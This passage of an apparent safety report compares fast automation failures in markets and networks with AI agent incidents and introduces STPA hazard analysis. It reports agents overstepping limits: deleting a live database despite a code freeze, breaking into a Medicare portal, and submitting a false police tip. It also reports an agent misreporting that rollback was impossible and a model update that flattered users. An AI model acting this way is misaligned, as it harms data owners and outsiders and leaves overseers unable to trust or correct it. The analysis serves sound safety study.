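### Months of work with many agents

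Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, but the sessions in the study by Hossain and colleagues lasted about 20 minutes. A professional who has worked with an agent for months knows the code and will have to live with the consequences of a mistake, but has also approved thousands of harmless requests. The experiments cannot show which of these has more effect on whether people intervene in time.

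Usage data cover longer periods, but they record only what people clicked, so they don't show what people missed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, according to the text of Anthropic's study in The Greek Courier, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Experienced users may have learned to watch for trouble instead of approving every step, or they may give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often.

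A company could test whether its own staff can intervene in time by extending Anthropic's experiment to them. It could plant an occasional harmless test request among the real ones over several months, and compare people who supervise one agent with people who supervise ten.

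## Investigations of fast and widespread failures in markets and computer networks

Trading firms and network operators were running automation too fast for people to follow long before AI agents existed. Exchanges record every order, so investigators could often reconstruct trading software failures to the second. These accidents are useful mainly as evidence of what happens once an error runs at machine speed or reaches many computers at once. They are a poor guide to how often an AI model errs, because the software involved followed fixed rules.

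### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in little more than half an hour. The collapse began with E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from the official account, which staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published in September 2010.

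At 2:32 pm, in an already nervous market, a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price, and the sale took about twenty minutes. Within the previous year, the same group had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using human traders as well as programs that took price into account.

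The first buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within seconds and rarely hold much for long. They soon sold the contracts on, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, which made the program sell faster. According to *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010), this loop caused the collapse.

A little algebra shows how strong such a loop can be. Let *B* be the number of contracts that other traders exchange each minute on their own account, and let *n* be the number of times each contract from the program changes hands. The program's selling rate, *S*, then settles at:

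*S = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09n)*

With *B* at 10,000, the program sells about 990 contracts a minute if each one changes hands once. If fast traders pass each contract on five more times, the program sells about 1,960 a minute, because the resales add to the volume that sets its selling rate. If each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the rate keeps growing. The real market was more complicated, but the program's designers had assumed that high volume meant plenty of buyers, and some of the volume came from traders reselling the same contracts.

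By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. In the next 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Standing orders to buy, worth $6 billion that morning, had shrunk to $58 million.

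At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, E-mini prices steadied and then rose. But many individual shares kept falling, and between 2:40 and 3:00 more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3:08, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades.

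### The argument over what caused it

In the regulators' account, the large sale started the chain of events, but Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that several market participants thought the fund's sale was not the cause. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program never sent orders that would trade immediately at the prices on offer. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a later study of the program's trades that contradicts this, finding that half of its orders were of that kind. The same study suggests that the usual link between E-minis and a fund that tracks the same index may have broken down.

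In 2015 the US Department of Justice charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with fraud and market manipulation. According to Encyclopedia.pub, shortly before the crash he had placed orders for thousands of E-minis that he planned to cancel. Such orders make the market appear to have more sellers than it does. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but the crash might have happened without them.

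The high-frequency traders were the most popular suspects. Kirilenko and colleagues compared their trading on 6 May, second by second, with the three days before, and found that its relationship to price changes had not altered when prices fell. Together with slower market makers, they never held more than about 6,000 contracts net, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell. (This is not fully independent support for the official account, which drew partly on an early version of the same paper.)

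For anyone who tests components one at a time, the most worrying finding is that the traders behaved normally, though this is often read as clearing them of blame. A regulator who had examined each firm's software on 5 May would have seen the same behaviour as during the crash and had no reason to object to it. The danger came from the effect of many firms' normal behaviour on a program that used volume as its only guide. In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was no one culprit, which still seems the best summary of the evidence.

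### Knight Capital's forty-five minutes

The cause of Knight Capital's loss on 1 August 2012 is much clearer. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the regulator's case, traces the loss back nine years. Knight, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In 2003 the firm stopped using a function of this program called Power Peg, but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

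In July 2012 Knight replaced Power Peg with new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked, and no written procedure required a check. Knight installed the code in stages over several days, but the scheme had not started, so Knight could not see during the installation what the switch would do on the eighth server.

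From 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that said "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began to send orders and could not detect when to stop. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, nearly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with unwanted positions of about $3.5 billion in shares it had bought and $3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning.

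Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening but took much longer to understand them, because the account that held them mixed shares from several sources and the monitoring screen lagged under the heavy volume. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg too.

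Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, while the SEC puts it at more than $460 million. If the loss was spread evenly over the 45 minutes, Knight lost about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a halt after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $50 million.

The saving was probably larger than that, because the rate was not constant. The SEC's order does not give the time of the failed repair, but suppose one server ran the old code for the first 20 minutes, all eight ran it for the remaining 25, and each server lost the same amount per minute. The first five minutes would then account for only about $10 million of the loss. A smaller position is also cheaper to sell, since a firm that has to sell billions of dollars of shares quickly pushes the price down.

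An automatic limit on the size of the position would have stopped the orders sooner than any person could have. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares accumulated, but did not connect it to anything that could stop orders. If the firm's total position grew at a constant rate, it passed $2 million in less than a second, and even an automatic cap of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds. The loss would then have been about $7 million, if it had stayed in proportion to the position.

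Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that fault without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. Reason contrasts this kind of local repair with reforming the system.

### Whether pauses and limits work

A *circuit breaker* halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. In the United States, the whole stock market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, and closes for the day if it falls 20%. Since the Flash Crash, exchanges have also paused trading in individual shares whose prices leave a permitted band. With a *pre-trade limit*, the broker's software blocks an order before it reaches the exchange if the order is too large, duplicates another, or would take the firm past a set amount of capital.

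The five-second pause in the Flash Crash was a narrower measure. The exchange pauses trading when so few buyers are waiting that a chain of automatic orders would push the E-mini price more than six index points. Traders can add, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. The market then reopens with an auction, as it does in the morning. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause let buyers return.

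An exchange has an interest in concluding that the pause worked, and nobody can test what would have happened without it. The timing supports that conclusion, because prices had been falling for minutes and began to recover almost immediately after the pause. The comparison with individual shares also supports it, since they had no such pause across all exchanges and kept trading at absurd prices. But shares also had fewer buyers to begin with, and by 2:45 the E-mini may have been cheap enough to attract buyers even without a pause.

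Later experience is mixed:

- On 24 August 2015, exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times in about 470 shares and funds. The prices of many funds came loose from the value of the shares they held, partly because pauses in the shares made the funds harder to value. The post-2010 rules did not prevent a second crash of much the same type.
- In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the whole US market paused on four days. Trading resumed in good order each time, and the market still closed lower on all four days.
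- In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. Both thresholds were reached on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the rule. Investors who expected the market to close had a reason to sell before it did, which economists call the magnet effect.

A trading pause seems to help most when prices are falling because too few buy orders are waiting, and to do little when investors have received bad news and want to sell. It can do harm if people see it coming and rush to trade before it stops them, which is called the magnet effect. This effect matters less for a single faulty program, which does not act faster because a halt is near.

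There is less evidence on pre-trade limits, because a limit that works leaves no accident to study, so the case for them is mainly arithmetical. Knight's failure shows only that a rule requiring limits isn't enough. The SEC had required them since July 2011, and Knight had reviewed its own controls and concluded that it complied. But in that review it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the order program itself went wrong. The SEC (2013) later announced a $12 million settlement with Knight, its first enforcement action under the rule.

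### Traders that use the same models

The five-second pause in E-mini trading worked because there were buyers when it ended. Finding buyers depends on traders disagreeing about what a price should be, and central banks have begun to ask whether traders will still disagree when many of them use similar AI models. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms relying on AI could take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. The committee also said that a trading model might learn to profit from turmoil and act in ways that make it more likely.

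These assessments concern crashes that could happen rather than one that has. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, found some evidence to the contrary. They gave language models a classic test of herding, in which each trader has some private information and can also see what earlier traders did. The models relied on their own information more than people had, and followed the crowd less. However, when the researchers explicitly guided the models to maximise profit, they could be led to herd where herding was profitable.

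The two results can be reconciled. A herd forms when traders copy each other, and the models did less of that. But traders who never look at each other will still all sell at once if they have the same model and the same data. The herding experiment could not detect this because it gave each trader different information. Kim, Garg and colleagues' finding that language models make correlated mistakes is more relevant, though it comes from exam questions, not markets.

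### CrowdStrike and the shared update

The largest accident of this kind began with an update to security software. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside Windows, where it can watch for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a small file describing a new pattern to look for. The file referred to a 21st item of data, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing item, Windows crashed. CrowdStrike stopped sending the file little more than an hour later, but many machines crashed again each time they restarted.

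CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, about 1,800 for every second the file was available. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but they included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks, which buy this type of protection because their work is critical.

Withdrawing the file prevented new crashes but didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Often somebody had to start the computer in a special mode and delete the file by hand. If that took 15 minutes per machine, repairing them all would take over two million hours, or about a year's work for a thousand people. The time to stop, as defined earlier, is a poor guide to how long the harm lasts when every copy needs its own repair.

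Each computer was reliable on its own. CrowdStrike's automatic check had passed the file, and its earlier tests of the feature had never made the software read the 21st item. The company sent this type of file to all customers at once because new attacks spread quickly, and afterwards it promised to release such files in stages. If the first stage had covered 1% of the machines, and CrowdStrike had waited long enough to notice the crashes, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. A developer that updates the model behind many companies' agents also has to choose between updating them all quickly and updating them in stages. A faulty model is harder to catch with a staged release than a faulty file that crashes computers, because crashes are easy to notice.

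### The outages of November 2026

Speed can also cause failures indirectly, by putting pressure on the people who maintain a system. This is one explanation for a run of US outages in November 2026. By then AI models had found thousands of security flaws in widely used software, and attackers could use similar models to find them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on repairs.

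The most disruptive of the outages was in air traffic control. On 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departures for about five hours, which disrupted more than 18,000 flights over three days. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) describes a flood of 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which was enough to destabilise old equipment that carried radio and radar data. The network recovered after the contractor, L3Harris, blocked traffic from two sites, in Arkansas and Texas. The FAA then disabled the function involved on about 60 similar routers that might have had the same problem.

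L3Harris attributed the flood to two incompatible types of router and a recent change from copper to fibre, according to The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made one of the devices, replied that its device had worked exactly as configured. Both companies could be right, since parts can each work as specified and still be incompatible, as with the legs and software of the Mars Polar Lander.

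Several other organisations had failures within days. Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, and Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, collected their explanations:

| What failed | Explanation from the organisation or its contractor | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's email service, for nearly a day | Two software bugs, one of them undetected for three months | Deutscher |
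| Air traffic communications | Incompatible routers | The Straits Times |
| JPMorgan Chase's banking services | An internal software bug | Walker |
| United Airlines' applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technology problem | Walker |
| The National Security Agency's (NSA) classified network | No cause given, but not an attack | Deutscher |

None of these explanations mentions AI. But a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026, *'A failure of implementation'*) that the NSA and banking outages were linked to botched patches for flaws found by AI. Three unnamed people had told a newspaper that bank executives and the NSA gave Congress a similar account. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, said on the record that companies were patching on a much larger scale than before. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*,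 reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent glitches at banks on patching prompted by AI.

On this reading, AI caused the failures by giving maintenance staff several times as much work and a reason to hurry. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams don't always have time to fully test every update. This is compatible with JPMorgan Chase's explanation of an internal software bug, since a rushed patch can introduce one.

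The other reading is that several unrelated systems happened to fail in the same week. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had very little in common and were the kind of cascading failure that engineers have known for decades. The public explanations of the two largest incidents support this view. The router trouble followed a hardware upgrade, and one of Microsoft's bugs was three months old.

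Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million US reports in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But there had been only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. A few very large outages would produce both numbers, because the number of reports depends on how many people are affected as well as how many outages there are. Neither number is surprising, since some week has to be the highest of the year and, if outages occur at random with an average of five a month, about one month in four has three or fewer.

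The second count weakens the strongest version of the AI explanation. Suppose security patches used to cause one of the five major outages in a typical month. If the number of patches rose eightfold, as Microsoft's count of fixed flaws did, and each patch carried the same risk, there would now be about 12 major outages a month. The chance of seeing three or fewer would be about 1 in 400. But patches may have caused far less than one major outage a month before the increase, and the number of risky changes may have grown much less than eightfold, because one monthly update can fix hundreds of flaws. Downdetector also misses failures that the public never sees, such as the one at the NSA.

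The evidence that hurried patching contributed is therefore moderate for the banks. Moynihan, an executive with access to the facts, has said publicly that it did, though he can speak with authority only about his own bank. The evidence for the NSA is second-hand, and the published explanations for the air traffic control and Microsoft failures give other causes. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) grouped all of these cases under a headline that few of them support.

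Each organisation has records that would show which change set off its failure, whether that change was a security patch, whether an AI model had found the flaw it fixed, and how much testing it received compared with patches a year earlier. The testing comparison matters most for a claim about pace, and a company is unlikely to publish it unless an investigator has the power to require it.

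## Incidents caused by AI systems in use

The SEC could make Knight Capital hand over its records, but public information about failures of AI agents comes mostly from users' posts, unnamed employees and the companies' own disclosures. These accounts sometimes contradict each other. A few cases have enough detail to compare how fast the system acted, how many people it affected, how long it took anyone to notice, and whether the damage could be undone.

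### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without his permission. Tom's Hardware reported that on the ninth day of the trial he discovered it had deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent wrote that it had destroyed months of work in seconds and that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. But Lemkin did recover the data, according to Fortune (2025). The agent's report was therefore wrong about what he most needed to know, and a more trusting user might have given up. Its claim about how quickly the damage happened may also be unreliable.

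Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones. It was also improving rollback and building a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separating the databases keeps live data out of the agent's reach even if it ignores an instruction such as Lemkin's freeze.

### Amazon's thirteen-hour outage

In mid-December 2025, a customer system at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, stopped working for 13 hours. Engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Standard. The Financial Times relied on four unnamed people, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, and one of them called the outages small but entirely foreseeable.

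Amazon rejects the newspaper's explanation and blames user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. It says the same problem could arise with any developer tool or with a person working by hand. It also says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted it about the interruption. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

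Both explanations can be true. The agent may have deleted the environment, but only because somebody had given it too much access. In Reason's terms, the access was a latent condition. Whether using an agent made the outage more likely depends on what an engineer with the same access would have done. The Decoder reports that Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That would be reassuring if the company had compared mistakes per change for agents and for people, but it may have seen no evidence because nobody made the comparison.

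### A ChatGPT update that flattered everyone

The Replit and Kiro failures each affected one customer's data or one service, but a flawed model update can affect many more people. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and took about a day to finish.

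OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and so had a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's manner was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released it. The trial was in effect a staged release, the precaution that CrowdStrike adopted after its faulty update. It did not reveal the fault because people tend to like flattery. OpenAI could restore the old model, but users had already received three days of bad advice.

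### Two failures that nobody noticed for weeks

The best record of a delay comes from Australia, where a senator's request led the government to publish almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the incident happened during training and evaluation.

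OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of past runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and saw the message almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard of it on 19 September, 92 days after the breach. OpenAI took at most 54 of those days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it, and the Australian government took the remaining nine.

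OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, deleted anything or kept its access. But for nearly three months the agency did not know about the weakness and so could not repair it, and a malicious attacker might have found it too. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the incident may also have compromised three other government systems. *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026) calls the breach the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and reports that OpenAI apologised and promised money for Australia's cyber defences.

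The other slow discovery involved a much smaller act. On 18 July, in an internal test, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as if it were someone who might know something, and submitted it. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

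The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident. Most of that time seems to have passed before the company knew about it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), drawing on a local television report, says Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September. If so, Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it.

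The spam filter kept detectives from following a false lead, but it also hid the tip from the only people outside Anthropic who could have noticed it. A defence that blocks errors without reporting them can leave everyone unaware of them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and other cases, some of which involved federal, state and local government websites. The model submitted sensitive forms in some cases and worked around restrictions on data in others. The company says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. It withholds the names of the organisations at their request, which makes this claim hard for outsiders to check.

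### Comparing the five cases

| Case | How fast the AI acted | How far the failure reached | Time until someone responsible knew | Could anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Seconds, by the agent's account | One company's database | Unclear | Yes, by rollback |
| Kiro | Not public | One service in one region | Not public; the outage lasted 13 hours | Yes |
| ChatGPT update | In every affected conversation | Up to about 500 million weekly users | About three days | The model, but not its advice |
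| Medicare portal | Within about an hour | One portal, possibly three other systems | Up to 54 days for OpenAI, 84 for the agency | The weakness, but not the access to data |
| False police tip | One submission | One police website | 72 days for Anthropic, 81 for the police | Yes, as nobody had acted on it |

In the two slowest cases, the harmful actions had ended by themselves long before anyone noticed. The time to stop was short, and a better way to halt the agent would have made no difference. OpenAI and Anthropic needed a better way to find out what their agents had already done. Random checks seldom catch faults this rare, so searching for particular kinds of action, such as every form an agent submits to a government website, would probably work better.

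The two slow cases also affected outsiders who did not know that an agent had visited, whereas Lemkin noticed the missing database because it was his. Five cases chosen partly for their delays cannot establish a pattern, but it is plausible that harm takes longer to discover when the people affected do not know about the agent. This would apply equally to agents that customers run, and the customers might never search the logs.

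### The Carnegie Mellon study

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined a much larger collection of incidents. The Carnegie Mellon University team started with 3,754 records from two public databases, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, as they stood on 17 June 2026. They searched for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each candidate against its news sources and dropped 255 because they involved no agent, no actual failure, or no breakdown between the agent and people, which left 695 incidents.

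An incident counted as low autonomy if a person took part in each contribution the system made, and as high autonomy if the system took the lead while people delegated, approved or watched. Ordinary chatbots and voice assistants counted as low-autonomy agents. There were 453 low-autonomy incidents and 242 high-autonomy incidents.

The researchers sorted the breakdowns into 12 failure modes, and one incident can involve several. Five modes arise while the agent is working: people do not know what role it plays, cannot tell where its information came from, cannot see what it is doing, cannot constrain it, or find that it has gone beyond their request. Four concern what happens after an error, which may go undetected, leave no time to intervene, continue despite an attempt to stop it, or be impossible to repair. The other three develop over time, as the agent's behaviour drifts, its permissions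 spread to new tasks, or people come to depend on it.

All 12 modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly because they built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents. The modes are also so broad that each was likely to appear at least once among the 242 high-autonomy cases.

The counts for individual modes differ more. The table shows the counts for three modes, along with each mode's share of the high-autonomy and low-autonomy incidents.

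| Failure mode | Incidents with this mode | Of these, high autonomy | Share of all 242 high-autonomy incidents | Share of all 453 low-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failure is visible, but nobody has a real chance to stop it | 60 | 54 (90%) | 22% | 1% |
| Someone tries to stop it or hand over to a person, and fails | 42 | 17 (40%) | 7% | 6% |
| Nobody notices before the error affects later actions or people | 152 | 38 (25%) | 16% | 25% |

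Across both levels of autonomy, 60 incidents left no real chance to intervene, and 54 of them (90%) were at high autonomy. Those 54 were 22% of the 242 high-autonomy incidents. The 90%, 40% and 25% should be compared with 35%, high autonomy's share of the whole collection.

In one of the 54, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds. In one of the 17, a director of alignment at Meta saw an agent start to delete her emails and repeatedly told it to stop. It had deleted more than 200 by the time she reached her computer and ended the program.

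Some of the large difference between 22% and 1% follows from the definitions, because a person who takes part in every step usually has a chance to object. The six exceptions at low autonomy include cases where the output reached the public as soon as the system produced it, such as an Apple news alert that announced the winner of a darts final before the match took place. High-autonomy incidents also come mostly from later years, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products. The figures still support the view that people lose chances to intervene outside the laboratory too, as the experiments on supervision would lead one to expect.

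Undetected errors make up a smaller share of recorded incidents at high autonomy than at low, probably because outsiders have less chance to find them rather than because autonomy prevents them. An error enters a database only once somebody has detected it. When the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a report with invented references, an academic who read it could spot them, but an error in an agent's logs may be visible only to the company that holds them. Both the Medicare breach and the police tip would be missing from any public record if OpenAI and Anthropic had not searched and then told someone what they found.

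### Why counts of incidents are not rates

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

*recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures that reach the record*

An incident database gives only the number of recorded incidents, which depends on how much AI systems are used, how often they fail per use, and what share of failures gets recorded. Suppose that recorded incidents triple in a year while use grows 4.6-fold, Epoch AI's figure for the growth in capacity to run agents. If the share of failures that gets recorded stays the same, failures per use have fallen by about a third. If journalists have lost interest and report half the share they used to, failures per use have risen by about 30%.

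Journalists are more likely to report a failure by an AI agent than the same failure by a person, because it is more interesting. If an engineer had manually deleted Amazon's cost-reporting service in one region, the Financial Times probably would not have reported it. Wang and colleagues expect the record to over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news, and to miss failures that organisations catch internally.

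The entries can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, describes the loss of Lemkin's data as permanent. But LatestLY reproduces his post of 18 July 2025 saying that the rollback of his database had worked. The entry under AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* correctly treats the agent's claim about rollback as false. A count of irreversible failures that relied on the OECD entry would wrongly include this incident.

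Errors like these carry over into studies. Like the Financial Times, Wang and colleagues describe the Kiro outage as at least the second such disruption, but Amazon says the report of a second event at AWS is entirely false. They also write that Lovable, an app-building agent, produced a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. By their account, more than 170 apps shipped with this flaw, and one of them exposed 18,697 user records. But they cite a 2025 database entry about Lovable's security in general and a 2026 article about a single app, so the 170 apps may not all have had the same fault. This matters if the case is used as an example of one error copied many times.

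Both databases also omit most of what a study of autonomy needs, including how autonomous the system was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, and whether anyone could undo the result. Wang and colleagues had to infer the autonomy level from news reports. Two of them independently coded 139 incidents and agreed closely, so the coding is consistent, though it can be no more accurate than the reports.

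### How many incidents the searches miss

Wang and colleagues checked their search by reviewing a random sample of 280 of the 2,775 records it had left out. Of these, 23 (8.2%) met their criteria. If the same share holds for all the records left out, the search missed about 228 incidents and found roughly three quarters of the eligible ones. Allowing for sampling error, the number missed could be from about 140 to 310.

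None of the 23 needed a new failure mode, so the list of 12 holds up well. The proportions are less certain. High-autonomy cases make up 35% of the collection, but their share would fall to 26% if all of the estimated 228 were low-autonomy cases and rise to 51% if all were high-autonomy cases. The true share is presumably between the two.

That check covers only incidents already in the databases. The overlap between the databases gives a rough estimate of how many incidents are missing from both, and ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. Among incidents with "agent" in the title, Wang and colleagues compared 20 from one database with 16 from the other and found six in both, so the two together held 30. The first database therefore contained 37.5% of the second's incidents. If the databases had picked incidents independently, the first would also contain about 37.5% of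 all such incidents, and its 20 would imply a total of about 53.

This estimate could be too low or too high. Both databases depend on news reports, so they tend to include the same incidents, which makes the estimate too low. But an incident may be in both databases with "agent" in only one of the titles, which makes the overlap look too small and the estimate too high.

### The trend in 2025 and 2026

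The number of recorded AI incidents varies widely between databases. The OECD's monitor, which uses language models to collect incidents from the news, holds more than 17,000, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on people to submit reports, holds more than 1,600 (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *Move Fast and Mend Things*).

The AI Incident Database's entry numbers give a rough idea of its recent growth. The Replit case of July 2025 is number 1152, and the PocketOS deletion, reported in late April 2026, is number 1469. By 7 September 2026, the database had reached number 1642. If editors added the Replit and PocketOS entries soon after the events, the database grew by about 34 entries a month between those two cases and about 40 a month afterwards.

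The number of entries rose by less than a fifth, far less than the capacity to run agents. If entries tracked failures accurately, failures per use would have fallen steeply. It is at least as likely that the people who check and write the entries can handle only a limited number each month, so the count reflects their workload more than the frequency of accidents.

Rowe and colleagues looked for earlier signs of harm from AI in online posts. They used a language model to sort 5.7 million posts on the discussion site Reddit, from January 2025 to June 2026, and it classified 575,000 as being about harm from AI. Complaints about some harms jumped after particular events, while concern about agents' privacy and security failures grew steadily. Posts can reveal failures that newspapers never report, but they include worries as well as experiences. In a manual check, about three in ten of the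 selected posts were not about harm from AI. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and more often American than the public.

Dividing the number of complaints by the total number of posts would correct for a busier website, but not for wider use of agents. Calculating a failure rate requires a count of use from whoever runs the systems. Driverless-car companies count miles, so researchers can calculate crashes per million miles. For agents, the equivalent would be failures per million sessions or actions, with all of them searched for failures in the same way. OpenAI's review of billions of runs was a start towards such a measure. However, it mixed training with evaluation, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal lacked the safeguards of the public models, so a rate from that review would be a poor guide to how often the agents that customers use fail.

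## Hazard analysis by control structure: STPA applied to AI

Incident records accumulate only after agents have been put to work, whereas hazard analysis starts from a system's design. An analyst works out which states of the system would be dangerous and how it could reach them, ideally before anyone uses it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) does this by examining how people and machines control one another, as well as what might break. Engineers have used it for years on aircraft and medical equipment, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI.

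### Accidents as failures of control

STPA is based on Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident is a failure to keep a system within its safe limits. Leveson and Thomas's (2018) STPA handbook describes the parts of a control loop. A *controller*, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, gives commands to a *controlled process* and receives *feedback* about it. The controller has a *process model* (its beliefs about the state of the process) and a *control algorithm* (how it chooses commands). For an engineer, the process model is a mental picture of the system, and the control algorithm is the operating procedures.

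Older methods divide a system into parts, estimate how likely each part is to fail, and combine the results. This works well if the parts behave the same alone as together and fail at random, as valves and wires roughly do. It misses accidents in which every part works as designed, such as one on the car ferries of Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries carried the cars with their engines off, so the devices disabled them, and the ferry system stopped until tow trucks could clear the decks.

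A failure caused by missing feedback can also look like a weak component. At the University of Graz, the pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, while identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly as it stops, but the simulator's software did not simulate this dip, so pilots kept pressing the brakes. Leveson and Thomas recommend correcting the software rather than fitting stronger pedals or retraining the pilots.

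### A patching agent with no broken parts

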